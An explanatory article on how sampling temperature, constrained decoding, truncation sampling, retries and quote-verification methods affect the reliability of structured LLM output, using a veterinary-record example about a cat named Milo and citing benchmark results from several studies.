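As of late 2026, users can't set the temperature on several leading models. Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family reject requests that change it. Google still let users set it for Gemini 3 but advised them to leave it at the default of 1.0, saying that it had optimised the model's reasoning for the default and that lower values could cause loops or worse performance. Later Gemini models reportedly ignore the setting.

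Google's warning is plausible for any model that reasons at length before it answers, because greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text and a long chain of reasoning gives the model more opportunities to get stuck repeating itself. The settings that Pan and colleagues took from developers' recommendations for open models are consistent with the warning: a temperature of 1 for Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, and 0.6 for OLMo.

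The restriction predates the latest models. *Expressing Social Emotions* included an OpenAI reasoning model that allowed only its default temperature. The study still lists this model in its temperature comparison, with a small but statistically significant change in how much its ratings varied for one country. If both sets of runs used the same temperature, this difference came from chance or from some other change in the model or its software. Small effects in other temperature comparisons could have the same causes.

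A model that ignores the temperature setting is more troublesome for researchers than one that returns an error, because they may report a temperature of 0 when the model was sampling at its default. A temperature sweep on such a model would show no effect and make the model look robust to temperature changes.

Users may not notice that a model rejects a temperature setting if their requests pass through an intermediary service that removes unsupported options. Pan and colleagues report running commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, at temperature 0. If these two models reject the setting, something must have removed it before the requests arrived, and the models must have run at their default temperatures.

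Researchers can check this by writing a prompt that asks for a paragraph of text and sending it 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 1. If the setting works, there should be far fewer distinct replies at temperature 0, though outputs at that temperature often still vary a little.

### What remains of "set temperature to 0"

The advice still makes sense for extracting data with a model that accepts the setting, especially if the output includes quotes. It matters less for short JSON or one-word answers, which changed little up to T = 1 in most of these studies. With an open reasoning model, greedy decoding may make the reasoning worse, so temperature 0 is worth comparing with the developer's recommended value on a sample of real documents.

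Users who can't change a model's temperature have to rely on how well it follows instructions at the default. In the test on clinical guidelines described earlier, all of Claude Opus 5's quotes passed the verbatim check. Opus 5 is newer than Opus 4.7, so it presumably ran at its default. A strong model can evidently quote short passages accurately without a temperature of 0. Only Anthropic can now test whether Opus 5 would do even better at 0.

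Fixed settings also make research harder to replicate. Researchers outside the companies can't repeat the cat study's comparison of three temperatures on GPT-5.6 or Opus 4.8. They can only repeat runs at the default settings, which may include truncation or other adjustments that the companies don't disclose and could change.

A single run is also less reliable when the temperature is fixed at a default. At temperature 0, a second run usually gives similar results, but at a fixed default the output is sampled randomly each time. If a model has an independent 95% chance of copying each of 200 quotes exactly, two runs of the same test could easily differ by three or four percentage points (the 95% range for the difference is about ±4.3 points). Studies of these models need several runs and should report how much the results varied between them.

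Open models avoid most of these problems, because researchers can keep a copy of the model and control the sampling themselves. Robinson records the exact model and software versions, all the truncation settings and a separate random seed for every request. With those details, another team can rerun the experiment at the same temperatures or new ones.

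## What prevents these failures, and what does prevention cost?

A low temperature makes broken formats and altered quotes rarer but can't rule them out, and users of several leading models can't choose a low temperature. The software around a model can do more by blocking forbidden tokens, discarding improbable ones, retrying failed outputs, or supplying the wording of quotes itself.

### Blocking tokens step by step

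Constrained decoding blocks every token that would make the output break a formal grammar, which is a set of rules that defines all the permitted outputs. Suppose a grammar permits only these two:

```
{"present":true}
{"present":false}
```

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the basic procedure, which the software repeats for every token:

1. Work out which point in the grammar the output has reached.
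2. Give a probability of zero to every token that can't come next.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Draw a token and append it to the output.

If each bracket, name, colon and value is one token, the output passes through six states:

| Output so far | Permitted next tokens |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` |
| `{` | `"present"` |
| `{"present"` | `:` |
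| `{"present":` | `true` or `false` |
| `{"present":true` | `}` |
| `{"present":true}` | end of reply |

Five of the six states allow only one token, so its probability becomes 100% regardless of its logit. Claude Haiku 4.5 could not have opened its replies with a code fence under this grammar.

The model can still output either true or false as the value. In the earlier Milo example, with invented logits of 4 for true, 2 for false and 1 for "NA", the software blocks "NA" and rescales the probabilities of the other two.

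| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, before blocking | 98.0% | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| True, after blocking | 98.2% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| False, after blocking | 1.8% | 11.9% | 26.9% |

A finished output is therefore well formed at any temperature, but at T = 2 more than a quarter of the outputs would incorrectly indicate that Milo did not vomit.

This protection doesn't cover unfinished output. If a reply reaches its token limit before the closing bracket, it isn't valid JSON, even though the grammar allowed every token. JSON permits any amount of whitespace between elements, so a grammar that copies this rule lets a model write blank lines until it runs out of tokens. A stricter grammar can limit the whitespace. Describing the format in the prompt also helps. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that models wrote incoherent output when software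 enforced a format that the prompt didn't mention.

JSON Schema can require a non-empty quote whenever the answer is true, but it can't express some rules, such as that eleven numbers must add up to 1. A separate program has to check those rules after the model responds.

### What the engines enforce

The programs that do the blocking, called engines, support different parts of JSON Schema. Geng and colleagues tested six of them on nearly 10,000 schemas, mostly from real software projects. They recorded whether each engine accepted a schema and, if so, whether the one output it produced was valid. For the open engines, they generated outputs with Llama 3.2 1B using greedy decoding, allowing 40 seconds to prepare each schema and another 40 to generate the output.

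The table shows the share of all schemas that led to a valid output. The GitHub schemas range from easy (10 to 30 fields) to hard (100 to 500 fields).

| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, easy | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
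| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |

Outlines did worse than no engine at all on the GitHub schemas, mainly because it ran out of time. OpenAI's low figures have a different cause. Its service rejected 91% of the hard schemas, but every output for the ones it accepted was valid. (OpenAI's own model wrote those outputs, so its row isn't strictly comparable with the others.)

Ignoring one of a schema's rules is worse than rejecting the schema, because a rejection at least alerts the user. On the 45 categories of the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar let invalid documents through in 38 and Guidance in one. But Guidance failed to process at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. Validating the output afterwards takes little compute and catches violations of the ignored rules.

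These results date from January 2025, and commercial support has since spread. Lee and colleagues used built-in schema enforcement from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though only OpenAI's could enforce formats other than JSON. As of late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic promised that replies would match the schema unless the model refused or hit the token limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each supported only part of JSON Schema. JSON mode, an older feature, is meant to guarantee valid JSON but not any particular fields.

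Blocking invalid tokens can slow a model down or speed it up. In Geng and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B took about 16 milliseconds per token without blocking, 27 to 30 with llama.cpp, and 30 to 47 with Outlines. Outlines also needed several seconds to prepare each new schema. Guidance took 6 to 9 milliseconds per token, because it skips the model's calculation wherever the grammar permits only one token. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) describes a method that works out in advance which tokens each parser state permits, and reports speeds close to those of unconstrained decoding for JSON and three programming languages.

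### How blocking distorts probabilities

An engine checks whether a token can still lead to a permitted output, but not how likely the model is to produce that output. Suppose a form asks whether Milo's vomiting is related to his medication and permits only "related" and "unrelated". The model considers the record unclear, with these invented probabilities:

| First token | Probability | What the model would write next |
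|---|---|---|
| related | 40% | End of answer |
| un | 60% | "clear" (99%) or "related" (1%) |

The engine allows "un" because "unrelated" starts with it. It then blocks "clear", so "un" can only be followed by "related". As a result, the form contains "unrelated" 60% of the time, although the model gave that answer a probability of only 0.6%. If the software had instead drawn whole answers and discarded the forbidden ones, 98.5% of the remaining answers would have been "related" (40 / 40.6).

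Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the effect with Mixtral 8x7B. When they asked the model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepted only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%, because after a first 0 the grammar allowed only 00000. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, calculated the distortion for a model that gives both digits equal probability at every step. The grammar permits 17 strings, so 00000 should have a probability of 1/17, but blocking gives it 1/2.

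To avoid the distortion, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would then finish a permitted output. In the example about Milo, "un" would get 60% × 1% = 0.6%, and "related" would keep its 40%. Calculating that chance exactly is impractical for real grammars because it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues estimate it from repeated samples, while Özgü and colleagues train a small model to predict it from the state of the engine. On the grammars they tested, which covered logical expressions and database queries, the probabilities were about four to five times closer to the correct ones with the small model than with blocking alone, by a standard measure of distance. The small model took at most 1.25 times as long as blocking, whereas Park and colleagues' method took up to 20 times as long.

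A proof in *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. It shows that, for a fixed prompt and a fixed chain of reasoning, blocking never makes a correct answer less likely if the grammar permits that answer. At each step the software divides the answer's probability by Z, which is at most 1, so the probability rises or stays the same.

Both results are correct. In the example, "related" has a probability of 40% with or without blocking. Blocking changes the other 60% from a forbidden "unclear" to a permitted "unrelated". Nguyen and colleagues count both answers as wrong, but a program would catch "unclear" and accept "unrelated". *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of this outcome in small models, calling it "wrong answer, valid schema". The easiest remedy is to add "unclear" to the permitted answers.

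### Does requiring a format make the answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models reasoned worse when they had to use a structured format. On school maths problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% when told only to answer in JSON and 23.4% when also given a schema. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 74.7% to 49.3%, but Gemini 1.5 Flash barely changed. Haiku's drop may be partly due to parsing errors, which occurred in about 60% of its JSON outputs on this test.

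The worst results came from a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of four names. With JSON mode on, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every reply, so the reasoning couldn't improve the answer. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched free text, and it clearly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's choices among 49 possible diseases.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, replied on behalf of dottxt, the company behind Outlines, that the prompts weren't comparable. One JSON-mode prompt for the letter puzzle told the model "You must use the tool" but never mentioned JSON or named the fields. Kurt rewrote the prompts and tested Llama 3 8B with and without enforcement:

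| Task | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

Dottxt has a commercial interest in this result, and the gains are small. The letter test has 150 questions, so a four-point gain is six more correct answers. But the criticism of the prompts is sound, and later studies separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, which Tam and colleagues had changed together.

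Lee and colleagues made this comparison with six open models on maths, science and logic questions. The table gives their averages over JSON and three other formats.

| Condition | Outputs in a valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | Not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the loss came from asking for a format in the prompt. Enforcing the format greatly improved compliance and lowered scores by only another 1.6 points. Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. Enforcement could still lower scores sharply in a format that a model seldom uses. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on maths with enforced XML, because it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints"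 where the answer belonged.

Nguyen and colleagues held the prompt and the reasoning fixed and found that six Qwen models scored 1.1 to 2.7 points higher on the letter puzzle when software enforced the JSON format and required an answer of exactly four letters. Most of the benefit in their experiments came from rules about the answer, like the four-letter rule, because these eliminate some wrong answers.

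A demanding schema can hurt performance even without enforcement. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models 100 hard maths problems with a JSON schema that required them to restate the problem, list the known values, explain the approach and verify each step. A control prompt asked for the same content in prose.

| Model | Free reasoning | Same content in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
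| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost 36 points here but none in Lee and colleagues' tests, probably because the schema here was long and Haiku often ran out of tokens before finishing. Length doesn't explain every case, since GPT-4o mini's loss persisted with four times the token limit. Claude Opus 4.7 also did worse with JSON on competition maths, scoring 91.0% with it and 96.2% without, but the difference was only seven answers out of 133.

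Blocking tokens does little harm, as Kurt argued, but asking for a format can lower accuracy, as Tam and colleagues argued, at least in weaker models on hard problems. In most settings the effect is small. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found no causal effect of format on GPT-4o's reasoning in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Letting the model reason freely before it writes the JSON recovers most of the loss, and raised Haiku's score in Fan's test from 54% to 82%. When Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text and then convert the answer in a second request, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. The second request roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that added fewer than 15 tokens. The model reasons freely, and blocking begins only when the model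 signals that it has finished reasoning.

Extracting facts from a clinic note takes little reasoning, so prevention should have little downside for that task. Even so, a schema for Milo's record might work better with the evidence field before the answer, so the model finds the relevant sentence before answering.

### Discarding improbable tokens

Truncation sampling doesn't need a grammar, so it can also keep improbable tokens out of free text and quotes at high temperatures. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability exceeds p, while min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

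Suppose that at T = 1 the next word of a quote has a probability of 89%, a close competitor has 10%, and 1,000 other tokens share the last 1% equally. With top-p at 0.95 or min-p at 0.1, only the first two survive. At T = 2 the two methods differ greatly:

| At T = 2 | No truncation | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right word | 21.3% | 22.5% | 74.9% |
| Close competitor | 7.2% | 7.5% | 25.1% |
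| All other tokens | 71.5% | 70.0% | 0% |

The higher temperature moves most of the probability into the tail, so top-p has to keep about 930 tail tokens to reach 95%. Min-p removes every tail token, because each falls far below the cutoff of a tenth of the top token's 21.3% probability. But min-p can't remove the close competitor, which would now spoil the quote a quarter of the time.

Min-p's advantage in this example depends on the settings. A top-p of 0.25 would keep the same two tokens at T = 2, and so would a top-p of 0.95 if the software chose the tokens at T = 1 and then applied the higher temperature. That order worked better for Roush and colleagues.

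Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) made a similar point about tuning in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, a critique of the paper that introduced min-p. That paper had reported that min-p produced better and more varied writing than other sampling methods. They found that its analysis of human ratings left out data and misused statistical tests, and that min-p had no advantage on benchmarks once every method received the same amount of tuning. The dispute is about general text quality, so it doesn't settle which method is best for exact quotes. For those, a low temperature is the better protection where the model allows it, because it also lowers the probability of tokens that are almost as likely as the top one.

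### Trying again

If each attempt fails independently at a rate f, the chance that k attempts all fail is f^k. In practice, failures tend to recur on the same records. The table compares two cases with an overall failure rate of 10%. In the first, every attempt fails independently at that rate. In the second, 5% of records always fail and the rest fail 5.3% of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Still failing, if independent | Still failing, if some records always fail |
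|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

In the second case, almost all the benefit of retrying comes from the second attempt. After that, it is better to change the prompt, try another model or send the record to a person. An error message can help, but only if it describes the real problem, and in Verma's study Haiku's code fences hid that problem.

Retrying until a complete output passes, which is called rejection sampling, avoids the distortion that blocking causes. Park and colleagues note that it preserves the model's relative probabilities among the permitted outputs. The question about Milo's medication would take about two and a half attempts on average, but a long output under a strict grammar could take far too many. Rejection sampling also needs a temperature above 0.

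Retrying can also change how often each answer appears. Suppose a model answers "true" half the time and "false" half the time, and only "true" answers need a quote, which passes the check in 80% of cases. If the software regenerates the whole response whenever a quote fails, 44% of the accepted answers will be "true" (40 / 90) instead of 50%. To avoid this, the software can keep the answer and ask again only for the quote.

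### Guaranteeing genuine quotes

A schema can require a quote but can't make it match the record. Four methods can ensure that every quote the user sees occurs in the source:

| Method | What happens when the model would alter a quote | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Check and reject | The software discards the quote or asks again | Some answers end up without evidence |
| Repair | The software substitutes the most similar source passage | It may choose the wrong passage |
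| Sentence numbers | The model gives a number and the software inserts the sentence | A wrong number gives an irrelevant sentence |
| Restricted copying | The software blocks every token that doesn't continue a source passage | Blocking can push the model into the wrong passage |

Checking the output and rejecting failures is the simplest method and works with any model, but requiring an exact match will discard a quote over a single missing comma.

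Software can repair such quotes. FullCite, a system by Yeginbergen and colleagues, adds a document name and a quote after each claim. If a quote doesn't match, FullCite searches the named document for the passage with the highest Jaccard similarity to the quote, which is the number of different words the two share divided by the number of different words in both combined. It accepts the passage if the score is at least 0.7.

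That threshold would give mixed results for Milo. The tidied-up quote ("vomited twice on Tuesday") shares 7 of 13 words with the real sentence, a score of 0.54, so the software wouldn't repair it. The quote that wrongly has "not eating since" shares 9 of 11, a score of 0.82, so the software would replace it with the real sentence. That repair is useful because a reader would then see "eating ok" beside a claim that Milo had stopped eating.

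Having the model name sentence numbers removes the need to copy. The software numbers the sentences in the record before the model reads it:

```
1: Owner reports Milo vomitted 2x on tues, eating ok since.
2: No diarrhea.
```

The model then writes only the number:

```
{"vomiting": true, "evidence_sentence": 1}
```

Instead of copying a sentence, a model can give its number. A schema can limit the answer to the numbers in use, so constrained decoding can guarantee that it refers to a real sentence. The model also generates only one or two tokens instead of a long quote, which leaves fewer chances for a sampling error and is useful when the temperature is fixed. But hurried clinic notes often lack full stops, and the software may then number a whole paragraph as one sentence. Mistakes are also harder to spot, because a wrong number doesn't show which sentence the model was trying to cite,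 as a misspelt quote would.

Anthropic's citation feature, launched in January 2025, uses a related method. It divides the user's documents into sentences, and the software supplies the quoted text from the locations the model cites. As of late 2025, users couldn't combine the feature with an enforced JSON schema, so they had to choose between guaranteed verbatim quotation and guaranteed output format.

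Restricted copying is constrained decoding with the source as the grammar. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) used it in GopherCite, an early system for answering questions with evidence. The model wrote its claim freely until it produced a special token that opened a quote. Inside the quote, the software permitted only tokens that continued an unbroken passage from the source documents or ended the quote. If the source read "Milo vomitted 2x", a model that had copied the first two words could write "2x" next but not "twice".

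This method has the distortion described earlier. Suppose the model is quoting from the record that says "Visit on 3 May: vomiting daily. Visit on 10 May: no vomiting, eating well." It has started the quote with "vomiting" and gives a probability of 90% to "every" (as in "every day"), 6% to a comma and 4% to "daily". "Every" never follows "vomiting" in the source, so the software blocks it. This raises the comma's probability to 60%, and the comma leads to "vomiting, eating well", the misleading shortened quote from earlier.

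Restricted copying also requires control over the model's sampling, which users of commercial models don't have. If a record is short, they can get a similar effect by listing its sentences in the schema as the only permitted values for the evidence field.

FullCite allows a direct comparison of three approaches. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the quotes matched the passages marked as correct evidence.

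| Model and questions | Prompt only | Repair | Restricted copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general | 12.8 | 61.9 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, biomedical | 6.2 | 24.2 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, expert | 5.6 | 28.4 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, general | 12.4 | 41.8 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, biomedical | 28.8 | 20.9 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, expert | 16.0 | 30.1 | 27.3 |

Repair did at least slightly better than restricted copying in every row, and both beat the prompt in all but one row. But correcting a few words can't fully explain the largest gains. On the general questions, Qwen's score for naming the right document also rose from 34 to 81 with repair, even though the repair step doesn't change the document name, so some other difference between the runs must have contributed.

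When restricted copying failed, FullCite retried up to three times, raising the temperature by 0.5 each time from an initial 0.7. The higher temperature makes the same failure less likely to recur. The restriction protects the quote's wording at any temperature, but the claim and the choice of passage become more random with each retry.

None of the four methods tests whether a quote supports its claim. They may even make a weak quote more persuasive, since the reader knows it is genuine. Even where scores in the table rise above the twenties, many quotes miss the marked evidence. On the biomedical questions, 82% of the citations came from the first two of five documents, which suggests that position influenced the choice. After the string check, a person or another model still has to judge separately whether the quote supports the claim.
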